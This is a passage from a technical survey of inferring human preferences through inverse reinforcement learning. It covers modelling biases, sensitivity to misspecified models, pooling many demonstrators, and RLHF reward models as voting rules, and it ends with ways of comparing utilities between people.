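Mindermann and Armstrong argue that the reasonable explanation is much more complex than the contrived ones. It has to specify the strength of every bias. For example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. A complete record of the walker's behaviour would not settle these disagreements, so any verdict on which choices are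 rational adds information that the record does not contain. The argument is plausible, but Mindermann and Armstrong present it as a conjecture, without proof.

They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that behaviour alone can't supply these. Assuming that people usually get more of what they want than they would by chance rules out the anti-rational planner. Assuming that regret is a sign of error helps with another example from Evans and colleagues, a smoker who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Either assumption could be wrong in a particular case. For example, the smoker may express regret only to please a doctor. But people often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

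### Learning someone's biases

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to rely only on weak assumptions, namely that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks and that the observer knows what the person wanted in some of them. Their opening example is a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. An observer who had seen the student overrun on other work, where the goal was clear, could infer that the student underestimates how long things take and did not want to miss the deadline.

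The researchers tested the idea on small grids with simulated demonstrators. Some were optimal, some discounted hyperbolically, some were short-sighted, and others were too confident or too cautious about the risk of slipping. Each type was tested with and without softmax noise. A neural network first learned to imitate a demonstrator's planning from 7,000 tasks with known rewards. The researchers then kept the network fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained the demonstrator's behaviour in 1,000 other tasks. The score is the share of the maximum true reward that a machine would earn by planning to maximise the inferred reward.

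| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Assume softmax choice | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Start from an optimal planner, then adjust planner and rewards together | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% |

The last row shows that the theorem matters in practice. Without known rewards or an assumption that the demonstrator is competent, the program learned almost nothing useful. Starting from an optimal planner was enough to avoid this failure, so the assumption of competence can be fairly loose.

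However, the network only approximates planning, which introduced new errors. For naive hyperbolic discounters without noise, an exact planner that ignored their bias scored 96.1%, compared with 91.1% for the learned planner. Shah and colleagues conclude that the approximation lowered scores more than the learning raised them, which is true of all their noiseless demonstrators. When the naive discounters also made softmax errors, the exact planner fell to 47.7% and the learned one reached 98.5%, though an exact planner that allowed for noise might have done much better.

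A machine can also score well by finding the best square on the grid and staying there, even if it is wrong about the other squares. With real people, the main difficulty would be finding tasks with known rewards. Researchers can pay volunteers for points in a game, but someone who plans carefully for money may not plan lunch in the same way.

### Planners who stop searching

People also fail because they don't look far enough ahead. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, illustrate this with a maze containing three gems, locked doors and single-use keys. A player who wants the blue gem uses a key on the first door towards it, then reaches another locked door with no key left.

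An observer who models the player's choices as softmax assumes the player knew what would happen. If wasting the key lowers the total reward by 5 and β = 1, a player who wanted the blue gem would be only e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, as likely to waste the key as to take the best action. The observer would therefore tend to reject the correct conclusion that the player wanted the blue gem. An observer who allows for a limited search can accept that the player wanted it and overlooked the second door.

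In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, the player searches for a plan but gives up after considering a random number of positions. The player then carries out the most promising partial plan and searches again when that plan runs out. The observer's program keeps a collection of possible goals and plans, extends the plans as the player moves, and gives less weight to those inconsistent with the moves.

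The researchers compared this with softmax inference on four tasks: driving a taxi passenger to a destination, collecting a gem, spelling a word with blocks, and attacking computer servers. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after a quarter of the actions and after three-quarters.

| Task | Limited search | Softmax | Softmax, given the paths in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
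| Taxi (3 goals) | 53%, 67% | 33%, 92% | 42%, 86% |
| Gems (3 goals) | 74%, 74% | 33%, 33% | 44%, 80% |
| Blocks (5 goals) | 78%, 91% | 42%, 56% | 73%, 96% |
| Servers (20 goals) | 65%, 87% | 5%, 5% | 94%, 100% |

Ordinary softmax inference did no better than guessing on the gems and the servers, mainly because 250,000 steps were too few to work out the best action throughout such large problems. The last column shows a version of softmax inference that received the paths beforehand and concentrated its computation on them. By three-quarters of the way through, it beat the limited-search method on every task. The table is therefore better evidence that the limited-search method is fast than that softmax is a bad model of error. On the gems, the limited-search method took 0.86 seconds per move, compared with 154 for ordinary softmax inference.

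Human judgments provide better evidence for the model itself, though only from a pilot study. Eight people watched ten paths through the maze, six of them flawed, and judged the goal at regular intervals. Their average judgments correlated at 0.89 with the limited-search method's inferences and at 0.51 with those of the softmax version that had the paths in advance. The limited-search method also worked reasonably well on paths produced by five people. Three-quarters of the way through, it identified the goal in 79% of cases for the gems and 73% for the blocks.

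The program could choose only from a short list of goals, and it relied on the normative assumption that players fail because they search too little. It would need a different model for a player who wasted the key out of impatience or because they enjoy opening doors.

### How much harm does a slightly wrong model do?

No model of choice will describe a real person exactly. If small errors in the model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, better models of human bias might not help much.

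Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, give a pessimistic answer. They score the difference between two rewards from 0, when the rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite order. Unrelated rewards score about 0.5. They prove that if the observer's discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, the standard models of choice can't guarantee an error below 0.5.

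The two-room flat shows how this can happen. Suppose that moving to room 2 is irreversible, gains 900 points at once and loses 99 points at every later step, while room 1 gives nothing. For an agent with γ = 0.9, the move is worth 900 − 99 × 9 = 9, so the agent makes it. An observer who knows about the 900 points but thinks that γ = 0.91 will conclude that the later loss is below about 89 points per step, because at 99 the move would be worth about −101. The numerical error is modest, but at γ = 0.91, staying is better than moving under the true reward and worse under every reward that this observer would accept.

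The example depends on a large gain and a large loss that almost cancel, and few real choices are so close. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case. A single pair of rewards can break the guarantee even if the method works for most others, and ruling out such rewards in advance may restore it.

They also report that an error in β does not harm the ranking of policies, because the observer can compensate by scaling the whole reward up or down. This works only if the reward is free to scale. In the school example, the weight on progress was fixed at 1, so a wrong β changed the inferred trade-off between progress and danger.

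Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied both worst-case and more ordinary errors in the observer's model of the demonstrator. They showed that when actions are continuous, for any set of demonstrations there is a possible demonstrator who differs arbitrarily little from the observer's model but whose reward the observer gets badly wrong. This demonstrator is highly artificial, because their behaviour departs from the model at exactly the recorded actions.

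For more natural demonstrators, they proved that

expected squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × D

where D measures how far the model's action probabilities are from the real ones, averaged over the situations that the demonstrator encounters. The constant c measures how sharply the evidence favours the best-fitting reward over its neighbours. If a better model halves D, it also halves the limit on the error. The proof requires that the probability of each action has a single, sufficiently sharp peak as the reward's parameters vary. Hong and colleagues found that this was plausible for many common biases, but they also give a simple navigation problem where it fails.

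They then tested the idea on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from the player's actions. The ten human players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to copy these players, then gave the observer a series of models ranging from a near-perfect pilot to this copy. As the model became more like the players, the error in the inferred position fell, and the researchers saw no sign that a small error in the model could make the inference disastrously wrong.

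Skalse and Abate object that squared error is a poor measure. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the same outcome are numerically close but lead to opposite actions. They add that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. The Lunar Lander test avoided both problems by estimating only one number. On present evidence, a slightly wrong model probably does limited damage when the observer has already narrowed the reward down to a few unknowns, but there is no such guarantee for an unrestricted reward function.

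### Learning from several imperfect demonstrators

An observer can specify only how far each demonstrator might fall short of the best, without modelling in detail how they choose. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies this approach with one optimal demonstrator and several weaker ones, such as a professional racing driver and some amateurs.

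Suppose the professional takes line A through a corner, an amateur takes line B, and they drive identically afterwards. The professional's choice shows that A is at least as good as B, but not how much better it is. If the observer also knows that the amateur loses at most 0.2 in total, A can be at most 0.2 better. An amateur who also took line A would have added no information. Weaker demonstrators are therefore most useful when they behave differently from the best one and still do nearly as well.

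*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) shows that an expert demonstrator isn't always necessary. The observer sets a limit on each demonstrator's loss and keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. Adding demonstrators can only shrink this set. If the demonstrators are close to optimal, or if their mistakes are varied enough, the best policy under the true reward is optimal or nearly optimal under every remaining reward.

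The researchers tested this on a grid with 20 hidden portals. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal and behaved as if the others did not exist. The error in the table measures how far the truly best behaviour falls short of optimal under the inferred reward.

| Method | Error with 1 demonstrator | Error with 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on each demonstrator's loss | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |

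No demonstrator in this test was close to optimal, but each behaved correctly at one portal that the others didn't understand. Maximum entropy IRL failed to pick out this correct behaviour because it fitted the pooled data, and 19 of the 20 demonstrators acted wrongly at any given portal. The researchers found a similar pattern when they trained a small language model on arithmetic problems with demonstrators who each knew how to use one of five tools. With all five demonstrators, the new method's reward scored a correct answer higher than one with at most one mistake 75% of the time. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, which is worse than choosing at random.

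These methods avoid the reversed explanation by assuming that every demonstrator is reasonably competent. The limits are hard to choose because a demonstrator's loss depends on the true reward, which the observer is trying to find. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward, while one that is too generous excludes very little. When the limits are unknown, the 2026 paper suggests starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking the results.

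The demonstrators must also make different mistakes. If all 20 had overlooked the same portal, their behaviour would not have revealed its value. Similarly, watching 20 walkers who all give in at the same doughnut shop reveals little more than watching one. The method also assumes that everyone has the same reward, so it would treat a demonstrator who avoids a portal because they dislike it as one who doesn't know how to use it.

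## One reward from the pooled behaviour of many people

Suppose one driver always keeps to the left lane of a three-lane road and another always keeps to the right. An observer pools recordings of both and describes the driving with a single feature, lane position, which is 0 on the left, 1 in the middle and 2 on the right. The average is 1. A car can match this average by always driving in the middle lane, although neither driver did so.

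Maximum entropy IRL would infer a weight of zero on lane position, because choosing lanes at random also gives an average of 1. The car would then pick lanes at random, as if the data came from one person who doesn't care rather than two people with firm and opposite preferences. If the observer counts the time in each lane separately, as Abbeel and Ng did, staying in the middle lane no longer matches the pooled data, but repeatedly crossing from one side of the road to the other still does.

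### The case for pooling

Pooling makes more sense if people want roughly the same thing. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, assume that person i has reward weights

wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ

where w* is common to everyone and ηᵢ is random noise, drawn independently for each person from the same distribution. Each person follows the best policy for their own weights, and the observer records one trajectory of L steps from each of n people. The aim is a policy that does well under w*.

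They compare the result with a uniform mixture, a blend like Abbeel and Ng's that gives each of the n people's policies the same probability. Suppose a program matches the average feature totals of the recordings to within ε/3. With probability at least 1 − δ, its value under w* is then within ε of the mixture's, provided that

n ≥ 72d ln(2/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

L ≥ ln(3√d / ((1 − γ)ε)) / ln(1/γ)

Here d is the number of features, none of which exceeds 1 in absolute value, and w* has length at most 1. With 15 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 400,000 people, each observed for 46 steps. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that an earlier project on ethical dilemmas collected answers from 1.3 million people, so a sample this large is not unrealistic.

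This theorem doesn't need people to be like-minded. It holds for any set of individual weights, for the same reason as Abbeel and Ng's guarantee. It would hold for the left-lane and right-lane drivers too. Like-mindedness matters for whether the mixture is worth matching, and on that point Noothigattu and colleagues prove that

expected value of the mixture ≥ value of the best policy − O(d√u + ν√(d/u) + b/√u)

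where u is the average squared noise in a weight, ν and b describe how often the noise is extreme, and O(…) hides constant factors. For bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ, all three terms are proportional to σ, and the shortfall is at most some multiple of dσ. The growth with d is real in the worst case. More people don't remove the shortfall either, since the mixture always includes some whose noise led them to a poor policy.

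### Can the data reveal the best action?

An observer with unlimited data might hope to do better than the average person. Noothigattu and colleagues argue that in the worst case this is impossible, using an example with one state and three actions. The actions could be three cafés, scored on speed and taste:

| Café | Speed | Taste | Value if both weights are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
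| B | 1 | −0.45 | 0.55 |
| C | −0.45 | 1 | 0.55 |

The true weights are 1 and 1, so A is best. Each person's weights differ from these by bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 1. Someone with weights of 2 on speed and 0.5 on taste values A at 1.25 and B at about 1.78, so they go to B. With these scores, about a third of people end up at each café. Visit counts therefore don't show which café is best, and the average value of people's choices under the true weights is only 0.7.

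Noothigattu and colleagues then add two more features, which put B in the position that A had before. They argue that a third of people can choose each café whether the true weights are (1, 1, 0, 0), which make A best, or (0, 0, 1, 1), which make B best. Even an observer who knew everybody's policy couldn't tell the two cases apart. They conclude that no algorithm can be guaranteed to do better than the mixture in such a problem.

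This last step seems to fail for bell-shaped noise. People's weights on the new features are noisy too, and with all four features the noise affects A and B equally. A would then attract more people than B in the first case and fewer in the second. Choosing other features doesn't fix this. If the true weights shift in some direction, each person either stays at the same café or moves to one that scores higher in that direction. When the noise can take any value, some people do move, so the shares change unless the shift affects all the cafés equally, in which case the best café stays the same. An observer who knows how the noise is distributed can therefore infer the best café from the shares.

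Noothigattu and colleagues simulated 500 people with known noise, using the two-feature version of the problem, which they also consider solvable. Their algorithm looks for the weights that reproduce the observed share of people choosing each action. Over 1,000 runs, it found the best action essentially every time except at the extremes, even when few people had chosen it. Always choosing the most popular action failed whenever the best action attracted clearly less than a third of people.

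Outside a simulation, the observer doesn't know the distribution of the noise. An even split might mean that A is best and people's weights vary by about 1, or that B is best and their weights vary in some lopsided way. This is the problem of the unknown β again, now for a whole population, and it is enough to make the pessimistic conclusion a good guide in practice.

### Are people like-minded?

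Noothigattu and colleagues defend their assumption with an analogy the philosopher John Rawls drew in 1971. According to the linguist Noam Chomsky, competent speakers share a grammar but make mistakes when they are tired or distracted. Rawls suggested that people likewise share moral rules but apply them imperfectly. On this view, the differences between people's moral choices are mostly errors, so averaging is a sensible way to remove them.

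The analogy fits some tasks well, since taxi drivers mostly want to arrive quickly and people checking sums want the right answer. It fits the two drivers badly because the average of their preferences isn't what either of them wants, and calling both preferences errors doesn't change that.

The errors must also be independent. A temptation that everyone shares, like the doughnut shop, doesn't average out, so the pooled reward will include it. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that a machine may also behave badly if the values of the people it learns from are not centred on a reasonable moral system. Someone has to choose those people, and can't use the data to check that choice.

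### Sorting demonstrations by intention

The obvious alternative is to work out which demonstrations belong together. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, did this for unlabelled recordings, which might come from different people or from one driver who is going shopping on Monday and is late for a meeting on Tuesday. The observer sets a maximum number of groups and starts with random reward weights for each. The program then repeats two steps:

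1. For every recording, compute the probability that it came from each group, given the group's present reward and how common the group is.
2. Infer each group's reward again from all the recordings, counting each recording in proportion to its probability of belonging to that group.

Suppose two groups are equally common, and the first picks the left lane 90% of the time while the second picks it 10% of the time. A recording with two left choices and one right choice has a probability of 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.081 under the first group and 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.009 under the second. The recording therefore has a 90% probability of belonging to the first group, and the next round of inference gives it a weight of 0.9 for that group and 0.1 for the other.

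Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested their program on 12 paths through a small grid with puddles, five by someone who avoided the puddles and seven by someone who ignored them. They allowed the program five groups for sorting the paths. It found two distinct policies, which the other three groups duplicated, and it assigned the clear cases correctly. One path missed the puddles but could have come from either walker, and the program gave a 0.3 probability that it came from the one who avoided them.

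They also recorded a person acting out four driving styles in a highway simulator. Given a new recording in one of those styles, the program computed the probability that it belonged to each group, averaged the groups' rewards weighted by those probabilities, and planned using the averaged reward. This produced much better driving than learning from the new recording alone or from all the recordings pooled together. The styles were designed to differ, which makes the recordings easier to sort than ordinary driving would be.

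The observer still has to choose how many groups to allow. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, replaced the fixed number with a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows new groups as the data require.

### A reward for each person, with help from the others

Sorting people into groups assumes that everyone in a group has the same reward. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) instead gave each demonstrator a separate reward drawn from a population distribution, and inferred the distribution and the individual rewards together. One person's behaviour then helps set the starting guess about the next person's reward.

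The population average affects an estimate most when the observer has seen little of the person's behaviour. Suppose, as a simplified example, that people's weights on speed average 1, with a variance of 1. One short drive gives an estimate of 3 for a new driver, and such estimates have an error variance of 1. The best estimate is then 2, halfway between the population average and the estimate from the drive. After ten equally informative drives that also average 3, it rises to about 2.8.

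In tests on randomly generated problems, with 50 steps from each simulated demonstrator, the hierarchical model led to smaller losses than a model with one common reward, and its advantage grew with the number of demonstrators. The common-reward model slowly got worse as demonstrators were added, because it had to fit more and more different rewards with one. However, the simulated rewards came from the kind of population that Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf had assumed. With real people, a program that assumes a single cluster of preferences would pull its estimates for both of our drivers towards the middle lane, at least until it had enough data on each.

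### The values of 388 train passengers

Recent work tries to describe the groups in terms people would recognise. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) assume that members of a society agree on what each value means but disagree about how much it matters. Their program learns one shared measure of each value, such as comfort, and a set of weights on the values for each group. They call each set of weights a value system.

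The researchers used a Swiss survey in which 388 people each chose between two train routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. They took the relevant values to be saving time, saving money and comfort, and defined a route as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains.

A single value system for everybody agreed with 80.7% of choices, averaged over people. It put almost all its weight on comfort, which may be an artefact. In 28% of the comparisons, one route had fewer changes and the other more frequent trains, so the program was free to call either one more comfortable, and it could use that freedom to fit the choices. With three groups, agreement rose to 84.5%:

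| Main value | People | Weight on it | Who is over-represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.92 | No group strongly |
| Saving time | 88 | 0.70 | Business travellers (23%, against 9% overall) |
| Saving money | 38 | 0.89 | Shoppers (16%, against 8% overall) |

The program wasn't given the purpose of any trip, so this pattern is good evidence that the groups are meaningful, and it counts against treating their differences as noise around a common reward. But it doesn't show that there are three kinds of people, because each respondent reported only one purpose. The same person may pay for speed on a business trip and look for a cheap ticket on Saturday.

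The gain from grouping is modest. When Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead dropped the named values and fitted one flexible reward to everyone's pooled choices, agreement reached 96.4%. They conclude that a weighted sum of simple values can't fully express what passengers want. The flexible reward may also have memorised some answers, because each person compared different routes. In either case, a poor fit from one set of weights is weak evidence that people disagree, since the weights may fit even one person badly.

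*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends this line of research to sequences of actions. People compare whole courses of action, on each value separately and overall. The method does not rely on demonstrations because a reward learned from good behaviour may separate the best course of action from the rest but still rank the others wrongly. The program keeps collecting comparisons of behaviour that its current policies produce, so that the rewards become accurate where the policies will use them.

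The people in this study were all simulated. In one test, 15 firefighters of five types balanced professional practice against saving lives no matter what. The program usually found four groups and matched 96.8% of the firefighters' preferences on comparisons it had not trained on, compared with 92.2% for an earlier method. In the second test, 28 agents of 14 types weighed reaching a destination against safety and comfort. The program found four to six groups and matched 90.8% of preferences, compared with 89.0% for the earlier method. Some groups had different weights but behaved identically.

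In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues infer weights for individual agents, also in simulation. One of their tests uses a road network modelled on Shanghai's, where the values are correlated. If the fastest route is usually also the cheapest, a driver's choice of that route is weak evidence of whether the driver cares about speed or cost.

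### Language models trained on everybody's preferences

The most widely used pooled rewards today come from comparisons of text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. A program fits a reward model to these choices, then trains the language model to produce responses with high rewards. The usual assumption is softmax choice between two options, known here as the Bradley–Terry model:

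P(rater prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y)))

There is one r for all raters, so the model treats any disagreement between them as noise.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that a reward model trained on many people's pooled preferences ranks responses by their Borda count, given unlimited data and enough flexibility to give every response its own score. A response's Borda count, named after an 18th-century voting rule, is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative.

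Their motivating example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Suppose it can give three answers: essay tips only (A), essay tips with information about grants (B), or grants only (C). Of the students who rate the answers, 60% come from well-off families and rank them A, B, C. The other 40% need a grant and rank them B, C, A. Then

Borda count of A = (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6

Borda count of B = (0.4 + 1) / 2 = 0.7

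Borda count of C = (0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.2

Although 60% of students prefer A to both B and C, the reward model ranks B first because everyone prefers B to C. If C had not been included, A would have come first, with 0.6 to B's 0.4.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the fitted rewards rank responses in the same order as their observed average win rates. At the best fit, the win rate that the model predicts for each response, averaged over its rivals, equals the observed average. A response with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate against every rival, so its observed average must also be higher.

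They describe Borda as favouring responses that are broadly acceptable over those that some people love and others hate. That may be what a company wants from a chatbot, but critics of the rule have long complained that it rewards blandness. Borda is also sensitive to near-duplicates. Adding a reworded version of C would raise B's count to 0.8 and leave A's at 0.6, without any student changing their mind. Language models produce many rewordings, so the number of versions of each answer can affect the reward.

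Training then magnifies small differences in reward. In a standard form of RLHF, the probability of a response after training is proportional to its probability before training times exp(strength × reward). In the original example, B's fitted reward is only about 0.31 higher than A's. With a strength of 10, a model that used to give the two answers equally often would give B about 21 times as often as A.

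Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice. This looks like removing noise from the labels, but it makes the reward follow a different voting rule, Copeland's, which counts how many rivals a response beats by majority. A beats both of the others, so it now comes first and the chatbot's advice changes.

Neither rule accounts for how much the answers matter to people. Suppose the chatbot can give only A or B, and B gives each well-off student 1 unit of utility less than A but each poorer student 20 more. If these units are comparable between people, B is better by 7.4 on average. The students still vote 60 to 40 for A, just as they would if B gave the poorer students only 0.1 more and A were better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average utilities from such comparisons,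 even with unlimited data. The usual method does rank responses correctly if the disagreement is distributed in the same way around every response. This condition is another form of like-mindedness, and it doesn't hold when one answer matters enormously to a minority.

### Tests and remedies

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on a public dataset in which half the comparisons favour the more helpful response and half the less harmful one. They checked how often each reward model preferred the harmful response to a "jailbreak", a prompt written to trick a chatbot into giving one. Their method learns a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. A cautious version of the method judges each response by the low end of its range.

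| Reward model | Trained on | Prefers the harmful response | Identifies the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Avoiding harm | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning the range did not help by itself, but using it cautiously almost halved the failures of the standard pooled model with little loss of helpfulness. Caution works here because the responses that raters score very differently are both helpful and harmful. It would work poorly for the college chatbot, where students also disagree sharply about the information on grants and a cautious model might leave it out.

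Other researchers change the voting rule. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, design training objectives that approximate one of two majority-based rules, Copeland's or Kemeny's, so that developers can choose between rules deliberately. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the general point that every training objective of this kind contains a rule for collective decisions. But some disagreements don't fit any reward. If a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can express all three preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites several methods that drop the single score for this reason. One of these, Nash learning, trains the language model directly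 on which of two responses people prefer.

Who is in the group matters as much as the rule. If 60% of the chatbot's raters had needed grants, B would have beaten A under every rule mentioned here. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, a dataset from 1,500 people in 75 countries, as evidence that preferences about chatbots depend on the person and the context. It also cites work showing that a model's behaviour changes with the raters' demographics and with how developers handle disagreement.

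Keeping raters' preferences separate avoids some of these problems. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) found that separate reward models for different groups of workers predicted each group's choices better. The study is preliminary and did not test the text that a language model would produce with those rewards. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) studies a method that keeps groups' preferences separate while learning rewards, using 60 simulated raters in three groups that want concise, detailed or technical answers. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes a varied population, as Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf do, and examines whether a model can infer a new person's reward from a few of their choices.

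With a separate reward for each student, the chatbot could tell one about grants and help another with essays, without trading one student's preferences off against another's. A college that can print only one leaflet for all its applicants still has to decide how much weight to give each applicant's preferences.

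## Inferring each person's reward separately, then combining them

Anna and Ben share a household robot that has time for one job on Saturday: X, Y or Z. An observer runs IRL on each of them separately, so that neither counts as a noisy copy of the other, and finds what each job is worth to them:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.5k | k |

Behaviour doesn't determine the scale or zero point of anyone's utility. The observer has therefore set each person's worst job to 0 and Anna's best job to 1, which leaves Ben's scale, k, unknown.

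### The sum depends on an unknown number

The obvious rule is to do the job with the highest total:

| k | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | **1** | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | **1.1** | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.1 | **3** |

X wins if k is below 0.8, Z wins if k is above 1.2, and Y wins in between. The unknown zero points don't affect which option wins, because adding 5 to all of Ben's utilities raises every total by 5.

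The numbers within each row can be compared with one another. Anna's 0.6 for Y means that she is indifferent between getting Y for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of X and a 40% chance of Z, which her choices can reveal. But no choice she makes for herself shows whether the difference between X and Z matters more to her than to Ben. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, point out that doubling one person's reward, which IRL cannot detect, may change the best policy for the group.

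Under softmax choice, people who care more about a difference should choose more consistently. An observer can use this to compare how much different people care, but only if the observer knows each person's β.

Suppose k is really 1, but Ben is often distracted and has a β of 1/3, while Anna's is 1. Offered Y or Z, he picks Z only 54% of the time, whereas an attentive Ben would pick it 62% of the time. An observer who assumes β is 1 for everybody will conclude that k is 1/3, and the robot will do X. Ben loses influence because the observer mistakes his distraction for weaker preferences.

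### Looking for a common unit

Rust could convert Harold Zurcher's costs to dollars because he knew the price of an engine. Money could also put Anna and Ben on one scale. If Ben would pay $30 to have Z instead of X, and Anna would pay $10 to have X instead of Z, then k is 3 in dollars. But Ben may be willing to pay more only because he is richer. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that the most widely studied rules for combining preferences over gambles also involve an implicit choice of unit. They all amount to adding utilities and differ only in that unit.

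Many economists have denied that a common unit of utility across people has any meaning, following an influential argument by Lionel Robbins in 1932. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that people compare utilities all the time. For example, someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert can judge which friend would enjoy it most from what they know of each friend's tastes and experience. Such judgments are often wrong, but that doesn't make them meaningless. Harsanyi concedes that some cases may be hopeless, such as deciding whether admirers of very esoteric abstract art really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves.

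Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* also defends comparisons between people. Its unit is the economist Francis Edgeworth's just perceivable increment of happiness. If Ben could notice 30 improvements between X and Z, and Anna only 10 between Z and X, k would be 3. An observer couldn't learn these numbers by watching their choices. The unit also favours people who notice fine distinctions.

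### Giving everyone the same spread

A common shortcut is to rescale utilities so that everyone has the same range from worst to best. For Anna and Ben, this sets k to 1 and the robot does Y. Equalising the variances instead gives a k of about 1.007, so the robot still does Y.

The two rules can differ a lot when there are more options. Suppose there are 100 jobs, and Ben gives 0 to half of them and 1 to the other half. Anna gives 0 to one job, 1 to another, and about 0.5 to the remaining 98. With equal ranges, Anna has almost no influence on most choices. Equalizing variances instead would multiply her utilities by about seven relative to Ben's. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for equal variances as the best way to give everyone "equal say". The paper is mainly about weighing moral theories against one another, but the mathematics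 is the same for people.

Equal say is attractive when nothing is known about who has more at stake, but much less so when something is known. If X would cure Anna's headache and Z would save Ben a short walk, giving their utilities equal ranges would count the two benefits as equally large. Amartya Sen objected in 1970 that other rules are just as symmetrical, such as setting everyone's worst option to 0 and making each person's utilities add up to 1.

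An option that nobody would choose can also change the result. Suppose the robot could do a fourth job, W, which is as bad as Z for Anna and as far below X for Ben as Z is above it. Ben's range doubles, so k falls to 1/2 and the robot switches from Y to X. Rescaling separately for each decision can also produce cycles. With only two options, equal ranges give everybody one vote, so the raters whose majority preferences formed a cycle would give the robot the same cycle. *Statistical normalization methods* therefore recommends rescaling once, over all the decisions that might ever arise, but acknowledges that this is much harder in practice.

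*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents each stakeholder's preferences as a list of feature weights, scales every list to length 1, and averages them. This is simple, but if each feature runs from 0 to 1, it can give more influence to people who care about more features. Someone who cares about a single feature gives it a weight of 1, while someone who cares equally about four gives each a weight of 0.5. The second person's utilities span a range of 2 rather than 1, so they have twice as much influence on a choice between the extremes.

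### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to justify adding utilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives its conditions:

1. Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. So does the overall ranking.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

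The overall ranking must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

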